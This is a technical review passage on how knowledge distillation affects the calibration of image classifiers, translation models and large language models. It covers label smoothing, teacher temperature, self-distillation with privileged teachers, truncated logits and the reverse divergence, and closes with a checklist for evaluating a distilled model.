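Lee and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to underconfidence, and a short calculation supports this. If the right token is certain and the model fits its target, its confidence is about 1 − α, which equals H(p)/log K by the definition of α. With the remaining probability spread evenly over a vocabulary of 10,000, this holds only at a confidence of about 0.54. Higher confidence would lower the entropy, which would raise α and lower the target. The model's confidence therefore can't stay much above one half for any token. At an accuracy of 65 percent, it would be underconfident by at least 11 points, and by more when many tokens are uncertain.

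With a self-teacher, an α near 1 does no such harm, because the target is close to the teacher's own probability. If the teacher gives the right token 0.70 and α is 0.9, the target is 0.73. Confidence can still grow as better checkpoints replace the teacher, but only in small steps, and the teacher stops changing when validation results stop improving. This probably explains most of the good calibration. A small fixed α has little effect, since at α = 0.1 the same teacher would give a target of 0.97.

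These results come from small data sets, with 28,000 to 160,000 sentence pairs for training, compared with the 4 million that Kim and Rush used for English–German. The models were also small, with six encoder layers and six decoder layers. Overfitting is severe under these conditions, so there is a lot of overconfidence to remove. A large model that sees most of its data once would gain less. The method also takes more compute, because the teacher must process every training sentence too.

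### Smoothed teachers

If an overconfident teacher is a problem, training the teacher with label smoothing looks like an obvious remedy. Müller and colleagues found that it can backfire. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and distilled each into a smaller one:

| Teacher's training | Teacher's error (%) | Student's error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot targets, with dropout | 0.67 | 0.74 |
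| Label smoothing, without dropout | 0.59 | 0.91 |

The better teacher produced the worse student, but this is weak evidence by itself because the students differed by only 17 errors on 10,000 test digits and the teachers also differed in dropout.

Müller and colleagues ran a second, more careful experiment with small photographs in ten classes. They trained teachers with several smoothing rates, softened an unsmoothed teacher with several temperatures, and compared students whose targets were equally soft. Students of the unsmoothed teacher did better than students trained directly with label smoothing. Students of the smoothed teachers did no better than the directly trained students, and sometimes did worse, although the smoothed teachers were more accurate than the unsmoothed one.

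Müller and colleagues' explanation is that smoothing erases information about wrong classes that the teacher could have passed to the student. An unsmoothed teacher might give one picture of a car a noticeable probability of being a truck and another picture hardly any. A smoothed teacher loses such distinctions because it groups pictures of the same class into tight clusters. To check this, they estimated how much information the difference between two classes' logits carried about which training picture the network had received. Late in training, it carried little more than one bit, just enough to tell the two classes apart.

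Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, dispute the conclusion. They agree that smoothing erases information, but argue that the erased information is mostly about classes that are easy to tell apart, such as a poodle and a fish. For similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, they found that smoothing moves the clusters further apart, which should help the student. On ImageNet, teachers trained with and without smoothing were both about 76.1 percent accurate. The smoothed teacher's students were more accurate than the other's, at 71.8 percent against 71.4 for a small network and 77.1 against 76.3 for a larger one. Students of the smoothed teacher also did better on photographs of birds, but there the teacher was itself 1.6 points more accurate.

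Part of the disagreement may come from the temperature. Shen and colleagues ran their comparisons at T = 1, where the probabilities an overconfident teacher gives the wrong classes hardly affect the loss. Müller and colleagues tried temperatures up to 16, which give those probabilities more weight. An unsmoothed teacher may therefore be better than a smoothed one with a well-chosen temperature but worse otherwise. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) still described the two positions as contradictory.

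Müller and colleagues expected translation to be different. Their translation model got only about 80 percent of its training tokens right, so it hadn't fitted its smoothed targets closely enough to lose all distinctions, and a student could also learn from its mistakes. They left the question open, but Shen and colleagues tested it on German–English with α = 0.1, and the smoothed teacher produced a student with higher BLEU. Neither paper reports how well the students were calibrated, so the evidence on smoothed teachers covers only output quality.

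### How confident the teacher should be

In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) tested 17 teachers with two student designs, using only images. For the two designs, the teacher's calibration error, computed class by class, accounted for 92 and 90 percent of the variation in the students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for 68 and 56 percent.

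Their explanation assumes that an overconfident teacher's probabilities are a mixture of calibrated probabilities, with weight 1 − k, and the one-hot label, with weight k. If the teacher's probabilities have weight λ in the student's loss, the calibrated part has a weight of only λ(1 − k). With λ = 0.9 and k = 0.8, that is 0.18, so the student learns mostly from one-hot labels even though the teacher's probabilities have 90% of the weight.

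The remedy they tested was to divide the teacher's logits by 1.5 before distillation, in addition to the usual temperature on both models. Here are the results for two pairs of networks, without and with this step:

| Teacher and student | Teacher's ECE (%) | Teacher's class-by-class error | Student's ECE (%) | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | 9.3 → 2.9 | 0.081 → 0.131 | 16.9 → 8.7 | 72.7 → 73.7 |
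| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 11.2 → 3.0 | 0.100 → 0.089 | 11.1 → 3.6 | 75.3 → 75.9 |

Both students became more accurate and much better calibrated. But in the first pair, the teacher's class-by-class error, which had predicted student accuracy so well, went up. Kim and colleagues also found that students kept improving when a higher temperature made the teacher slightly underconfident. Students may therefore benefit from a softer teacher, whether or not it is better calibrated.

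The mixed target suggests why. On examples that the student can memorise, its confidence ends up near (1 − λ) + λq, where q is the teacher's probability for the right class. For a student that is right 80 percent of the time on new data, the ideal q is

q = (0.8 − (1 − λ)) / λ

The required teacher probability is 0.78 for λ = 0.9 but only 0.60 for λ = 0.5. The more weight the hard labels have, the more underconfident the teacher has to be to offset them.

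A well-calibrated teacher can also produce an overconfident student if the student copies its confidence but can't match its accuracy. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, report figures that fit this. They distilled four large image networks into the same small one, with and without mixup, which trains the student on blends of two pictures. Each cell gives accuracy and mean confidence in percent on CIFAR-100:

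| Teacher | Teacher | Student | Student with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 92.2, 91.9 | 82.8, 86.4 | 86.3, 87.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.5, 92.7 | 82.8, 87.4 | 85.8, 88.8 |
| ResNet152V2 | 82.6, 88.7 | 82.0, 88.0 | 84.1, 88.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.0, 79.1 | 79.6, 76.6 | 81.1, 77.5 |

The last two teachers, ResNet152V2 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, were not much more accurate than their students. Without mixup, each student's gap between confidence and accuracy was almost the same as its teacher's, with 6 points of overconfidence for ResNet152V2 and 3 points of underconfidence for ConvNeXt-Tiny. The first teacher was nearly perfectly calibrated, but its student was 9 points less accurate and 3.5 points overconfident. All the students were still far better calibrated than the same network trained without a teacher, which was 14 points overconfident.

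The pattern was weaker on ImageNet. Among the three strongest teachers, the worst calibrated produced the best-calibrated student. The weakest teacher, with an ECE of 0.152, produced a student with 0.194. (Medina and colleagues give the ImageNet student trained without a teacher an ECE of 0.127, which can't be right, because its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.159.)

In the doctoral thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) warns that matching a teacher's probabilities transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions, large language models can also pass on their overconfidence.

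There is less evidence from text. In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used BERT, a neural network for text, to sort questions and news items into categories. They first trained the teacher further with a loss that rewards entropy on examples that are hard for it. Where the teacher still gave a wrong category the highest probability, they moved part of that probability to the correct category. For example, if the teacher gives a wrong category 0.60 and the correct one 0.30, their rule moves 0.21, leaving the wrong category with 0.39 and the correct one with 0.51.

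A small student's average accuracy on five data sets rose from 88.2 percent with ordinary distillation to 92.5 percent with the full method. The first step alone raised it to 92.2 percent, although it made the teacher slightly less accurate. The gain was largest on data sets with many categories, such as 77 types of banking questions, where the alternatives carry more information. A vocabulary of tokens has far more categories, but the study includes no models that generate text.

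Its evidence on calibration is less convincing. The main comparison computes the ECE only over wrong predictions, where accuracy is zero, so the score is just the average confidence in errors. On the banking questions, the score was 0.28, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for three rival methods. A low score is useful for spotting mistakes, but a model could also get one by being underconfident about everything.

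Anyone distilling a translation model can soften the teacher's probabilities with a separate temperature, which adds almost no computation. They should still check the signed gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy on held-out text.

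## Overconfidence in distilled large language models

Developers distil language models at several stages of training, and the effect on calibration depends on what the student learns from. In pretraining, the student trains on ordinary text to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) lists Google's Gemma and Apple's AFM among the model families trained this way. In later training, the teacher often generates answers to a set of prompts, and the student trains on those answers with ordinary cross-entropy. This second method works even if the provider doesn't reveal the teacher's probabilities.

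On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student answers the prompt, and the teacher computes its own probabilities at every position in the student's answer. The student therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes, which teacher forcing never shows it. For a prompt x and a student's answer y, the usual loss is

L = Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Here p is the student's distribution and q is the teacher's. KL(p‖q) is called the reverse divergence because the student's distribution comes first. Ordinary distillation minimises the forward divergence, KL(q‖p).

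### Inheriting a teacher's overconfidence

A student that matches its teacher's probabilities also matches the teacher's calibration errors. In *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020), student image classifiers had almost the same ECE as their teachers when training applied a temperature to both models. Applying the temperature only to the teacher generally made the students better calibrated than their teachers.

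*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* describes a similar problem with a language model as the teacher. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered algebra problems from AQuA-RAT, a collection with five options per question, and taught a classifier with 86 million parameters. The researchers suspected that the teacher's inner layers contained information that its output probabilities lost. They therefore trained a probe, a small network that reads the teacher's hidden states (the vectors inside its layers) and predicts the right option. A second student learned from the probe's probabilities:

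| Model | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5 | 44.7 |
| Student taught by the teacher | 48 | 26.6 |
| Probe | 52 | 50.3 |
| Student taught by the probe | 35.5 | 29.4 |

The ordinary student had much of the teacher's confidence, but its accuracy was not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing. It was overconfident by 21 points, compared with 6 for the probe's student.

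The improvement may not come from the hidden states, because the probe was also trained on the correct answers. Using the same answers to fit a temperature to the teacher would correct its confidence with less compute. The probe didn't clearly improve accuracy either, since a student trained on the correct answers alone reached 29.3 percent.

### Teachers that have seen the solution

In recent self-distillation methods, the teacher is the same language model as the student, but with extra information in its prompt. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that this causes overconfidence. If the teacher's prompt includes the solution, its high confidence is justified. The student is given only the question, so it learns to imitate a level of confidence that its own input doesn't justify.

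The study examined two methods. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher's prompt contains a correct example response. In self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), it contains one of the student's own attempts that a checking program has accepted. The model ends each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the loss also covers the confidence tokens. All of the study's calibration scores are for this verbalised confidence, so they don't show whether the token probabilities are calibrated.

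### Testing the three propositions

Zhang and colleagues support their argument with three propositions. Let μ(x) be the student's chance of answering question x correctly, and let μ_T(x, z) be the chance of a correct answer given both x and the extra information z.

The first proposition is that if z contains information about correctness that x lacks, no function of x can reproduce μ_T. The best prediction from x alone, by squared error, is μ(x), and it leaves an average error of

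E[ Var(μ_T | x) ] > 0

Suppose the extra information puts the chance of success at 1.0 half the time and at 0.2 the other half. A student without that information does best by predicting the average, 0.6, which is also the calibrated confidence. Missing information therefore makes the student's confidence less informative without necessarily making it too high.

The second proposition concerns entropy. If A is the written answer, then

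H(A | x) = H(A | x, z) + I(A; z | x)

The last term, the information z gives about the answer, is positive, so the teacher's distribution is on average more concentrated than the distribution obtained by averaging over all possible z. The student is the model run without z, and its distribution need not equal that average. A model that is confident in a wrong answer might become less confident when given a solution that contradicts it.

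Zhang and colleagues add that the reverse divergence forces the student to become as concentrated as the teacher. They argue this only in words, but a small calculation supports them. Suppose the student can't tell ten two-option questions apart, and A is right for seven of them and B for three. The teacher has seen the solutions and gives the right option 0.99 each time. With the forward divergence, the student's best probability for A is the ordinary average:

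0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696

With the reverse divergence, it is a rescaled geometric average:

0.99^0.7 × 0.01^0.3 / (0.99^0.7 × 0.01^0.3 + 0.01^0.7 × 0.99^0.3) = 0.86

If the teacher gives the right option a probability of 0.999, the student's probability for A rises to 0.94, although A is still right only 70 percent of the time. This overconfidence comes from combining a better-informed teacher with the reverse divergence.

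The third proposition assumes that the extra information never lowers the average chance of success on any question and raises it on some. Its conclusion, that μ_T is higher than μ on average, does little more than restate this assumption. The assumption is reasonable, since a worked solution usually helps, but it conflicts with the first proposition, whose proof requires μ_T to average to μ(x) for each question. Both propositions can hold only if the first covers all possible hints and the third covers only helpful ones.

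The stated confidence also differs from the chance of success. The teacher scores an answer that the student generated. If that answer is wrong, a teacher given the solution could detect the mistake and favour a low confidence value. One possible reason it might not is that the example response in the published SDFT prompt ends with "Confidence: 1.0", which the teacher can copy. Removing the confidence line while keeping the solution would show how much of the overconfidence comes from that line.

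### Writing the success rate into the answer

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), replaces the confidence that the student learns to state:

1. The student answers a question eight times without extra information, and a program checks the answers. If five are right, the estimated success rate is 0.625.
2. The student writes one more answer, and the program replaces its stated confidence with 0.625.
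3. The program makes the same replacement in the teacher's prompt, so the solution there also carries a confidence of 0.625.
4. Both models compute their probabilities for every token of the revised answer, and training reduces the reverse divergence between them.
5. As the student improves, new attempts provide new success rates.

The reasoning comes before the confidence, so the teacher's guidance on how to solve the problem stays practically the same.

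Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard error of about 0.17 when the true rate is 0.6. Using fewer attempts gave worse results, and models trained with one to four attempts per question remained overconfident. With a single attempt, the target is always 0 or 1, and the reverse divergence then favours whichever value is more common, as in the calculation above.

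SDPO already generates several attempts per question, so the method adds little beyond checking them. With SDFT, the extra attempts increase the compute needed for training. Where no program can check the answers, the method can compare the student's attempts with an answer from the teacher, which is given the solution. For Qwen3-8B trained with SDFT, this raised the ECE only from 0.266 to 0.271 on science questions and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use.

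The target confidence depends only on the question, so right and wrong answers to the same question get the same target. The method can teach a model which questions it tends to get wrong, but not which of its answers to a given question are wrong.

### What happened to confidence and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tool use, where the model has to choose a software function and its inputs. Each cell gives accuracy, mean stated confidence and the gap between them, in percentage points:

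| Model and task | Before distillation | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0, 89.7, +58.7 | 49.1, 97.2, +48.1 | 80.6, 93.5, +12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7, 97.1, +32.4 | 67.6, 99.6, +32.0 | 66.2, 97.3, +31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8, 83.1, +49.3 | 45.2, 88.2, +43.0 | 63.0, 94.9, +31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4, 91.1, +36.7 | 67.6, 98.1, +30.5 | 68.0, 98.5, +30.5 |

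Distillation narrowed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in all eight cases, according to the paper's own figures, although the paper describes the gap as widening. Stated confidence rose every time, but accuracy rose more. The gap still stayed above 30 points in seven of the eight cases. Stated confidence was already so high before distillation that it had little room to rise, so this is a weak test of whether distillation causes overconfidence.

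The remedy lowered the ECE in every case and had little effect on accuracy, apart from gains of 3 to 5 points on three of the tool-use runs. The last column is added here for comparison. It gives the Brier score of a model that states its own average accuracy as its confidence in every answer:

| Model, task and method | Accuracy, without → with CaOPD (%) | ECE, without → with CaOPD | Gap with CaOPD (points) | Brier score with CaOPD | Brier score, constant confidence |
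|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science, SDFT | 49.1 → 50.0 | 0.486 → 0.266 | −11.8 | 0.281 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use, SDFT | 67.6 → 70.6 | 0.321 → 0.228 | −0.7 | 0.242 | 0.208 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science, SDFT | 45.2 → 44.8 | 0.429 → 0.176 | +8.1 | 0.260 | 0.247 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use, SDFT | 67.6 → 72.1 | 0.304 → 0.177 | +17.0 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
| Qwen3-8B, science, SDPO | 80.6 → 80.3 | 0.157 → 0.141 | −3.3 | 0.134 | 0.158 |
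| Qwen3-8B, tool use, SDPO | 66.2 → 70.9 | 0.298 → 0.133 | −5.7 | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science, SDPO | 63.0 → 64.0 | 0.286 → 0.241 | +22.7 | 0.210 | 0.230 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use, SDPO | 68.0 → 67.6 | 0.314 → 0.180 | +11.0 | 0.197 | 0.219 |

With SDPO, the stated confidences were always better than the constant. With SDFT, they were worse in three of four cases, so the remedy left a lot of calibration error there. Zhang and colleagues single out the gap of −0.7 points for Qwen3-8B on tool use as exceptionally good, but the ECE was 0.228, so the model was still far too confident on some answers and not confident enough on others.

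The tool-use test also appears to have only 68 questions, because the SDFT accuracies on it are all multiples of 1/68. That would give a standard error of about 5.5 points, which is larger than any of the accuracy gains.

CaOPD improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. After SDFT, Qwen3-8B nearly always stated a confidence close to 1, so it gave a right tool-use answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in only 8.5 percent of pairs. With CaOPD, it did so in 55.5 percent.

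An alternative is reinforcement learning with a reward that penalises miscalibration. One such method, RLCR, gave Qwen3-8B almost the same ECE on science questions as CaOPD with SDPO (0.143 versus 0.141), but lower accuracy (65.8 percent versus 80.3 percent). For Olmo, RLCR had the lower ECE on science questions (0.229 versus 0.241), but its accuracy was again lower.

The improvement carried over poorly to new tasks. For Qwen3-8B trained on tool use and tested on science questions, CaOPD lowered the ECE from 0.599 to 0.358. When the model was trained on science questions and tested on tool use, CaOPD lowered the ECE only from 0.329 to 0.307, and the model's average stated confidence was still 95 percent, while its accuracy was 65 percent.

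Zhang and colleagues also describe overconfidence as a "scaling law" that affects even the most advanced models, but their results for commercial models on the science questions are mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a mean confidence of 99.7 percent and an accuracy of 71.9 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, both figures were 83.8 percent, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. The comparison also can't show what distillation contributed, because the developers don't disclose their full training methods.

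### Well-calibrated students in pretraining

Distillation in pretraining can produce very well-calibrated students. Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers of seven sizes, whose next-token ECE was between 0.4 and 0.6 percent. They then trained students with 198 million parameters only on the teachers' probabilities, at a temperature of 1. The students' ECE was also low, and it fell further when the training text grew from about 4 billion to 128 billion tokens.

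Other students learned only which token each teacher ranked first. They became overconfident, and more training text made them worse. The first choice, like the beam search translations in sequence-level distillation, leaves out the probabilities of the alternatives. These students were well calibrated as predictors of the teacher's first choice, but their confidence was too high for real text.

The students that learned full probabilities trained under favourable conditions: their teachers were well calibrated, they saw the same preceding text as their teachers, and they had plenty of data. Self-distillation after instruction tuning often lacks the first two. The experiments show that distillation doesn't inevitably cause overconfidence, but they tested only next-token predictions, not whether such a student would state sensible confidences as a chatbot.

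A teacher's full probabilities take up a lot of storage space, so developers may keep only the largest few at each position, which can bring the overconfidence back. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that this truncation gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, and report that it harms calibration. For example, if a teacher gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, keeping the top two and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises 0.5 to 0.625.

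They instead store a random sample of tokens, drawn and weighted so that the stored probabilities are correct on average. They tested this on students with 300 million to 3 billion parameters. Training took less than 10 percent longer than with ordinary cross-entropy, and the students performed about as well as with full distillation.

### The case for the reverse divergence

The reverse divergence has an advantage for small students. As Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, the forward divergence trains a student to assign probability to everything the teacher might write. A student too small to do this accurately also assigns probability to text that makes no sense. MiniLLM, a distillation method from 2023, uses the reverse divergence to concentrate the student's probability on the teacher's likely outputs.

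If the student can match the teacher exactly at every position, the same probabilities minimize both the forward and reverse divergences. When it can't, the forward divergence tends to make the student's probabilities too spread out, and the reverse divergence tends to make them too concentrated. A developer who switches to the reverse divergence to improve the generated text should measure calibration again.

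### Softer targets and made-up content

Soft targets might also reduce hallucination, the production of false or unsupported content. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* that one-hot targets encourage hallucination by training models to rule out reasonable alternatives. They fine-tuned three models on general instructions, with and without a larger teacher from the same family, and had them summarise news articles. An automatic checker then estimated how well the articles supported the summaries.

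On short BBC summaries, the best setting for each model raised this score from 73.8 to 76.2 for Llama 2, from 79.2 to 80.9 for Llama 3.1 and from 76.0 to 77.6 for Qwen2.5. These gains are modest, since the scores of the models without a teacher had standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.7 across training settings. On a second measure of hallucination, Llama 2 did slightly worse with the same setting. The tests measure faithfulness to an article, not calibration, so a model could improve on them and still be overconfident.

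### When the teacher prefers a wrong answer

A teacher can also steer a student towards confident mistakes. Zhan and colleagues had Gemma 3 and Qwen3 students answer each question 16 times and compared the loss on right and wrong attempts. On a set of graduate-level questions, the wrong attempt had the lower loss in 59.7 percent of cases with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and in 65.6 percent with a 32-billion-parameter one. On easier mathematics problems, the figure was 22.8 percent with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher. This loss is a sum over all tokens, so differences in length may explain part of the result.

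They call this one of five "distillation traps". The others concern the training signal:

- Differences over very improbable tokens can dominate the loss when it covers the whole vocabulary.
- In mathematics, student and teacher already agree on most tokens, so only a few positions teach the student anything.
- A loss that uses only the probabilities of the tokens actually written ignores the teacher's views on the alternatives.
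- Estimates of the reverse divergence from text the teacher wrote are wildly unstable.

Zhan and colleagues then trained teachers to be easier or harder to learn from. They call this "calibration", although it has nothing to do with matching confidence to accuracy. A Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters solved 50.2 percent of the easier mathematics problems after ordinary on-policy distillation, 61.5 percent with the helpful teacher and 21.5 percent with the unhelpful one. The unhelpful teacher was as accurate as before this training, so a teacher's test scores don't show whether it will teach well.

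Students of the unhelpful teachers often gave fluent but false answers, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to inherited overconfidence. They inferred this from reading the outputs and did not measure confidence. As evidence, they note that one of 16 attempts was often right when the majority answer was wrong. But this means the attempts disagreed, so these students would count as uncertain if confidence were measured by the share of samples that agree, however confident each answer sounded.

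### Checks for a distilled model

- Score the teacher and the student, before and after distillation, on the same held-out questions. Comparing accuracy and mean confidence shows whether a smaller gap comes from better answers or from more cautious confidence.
- Compute the overconfident and underconfident parts of the ECE separately, as Kim and colleagues do in their study of teacher calibration, because the two cancel in the signed gap.
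- Measure every kind of confidence that the product will use, including any verbalised one.
- Use the prompt that users will have, without solutions or example responses, and include a task that was not part of the distillation data.
- Count how often the model states the same number, and how often a right answer gets a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one.
- Compare the Brier score with that of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on separate data.
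- Find out whether the student learned from full probabilities, the largest few, or written text. The last two can make it overconfident even if the teacher is well calibrated.
- Before retraining, try a temperature for the token probabilities, or a table that replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy measured for it on held-out questions.
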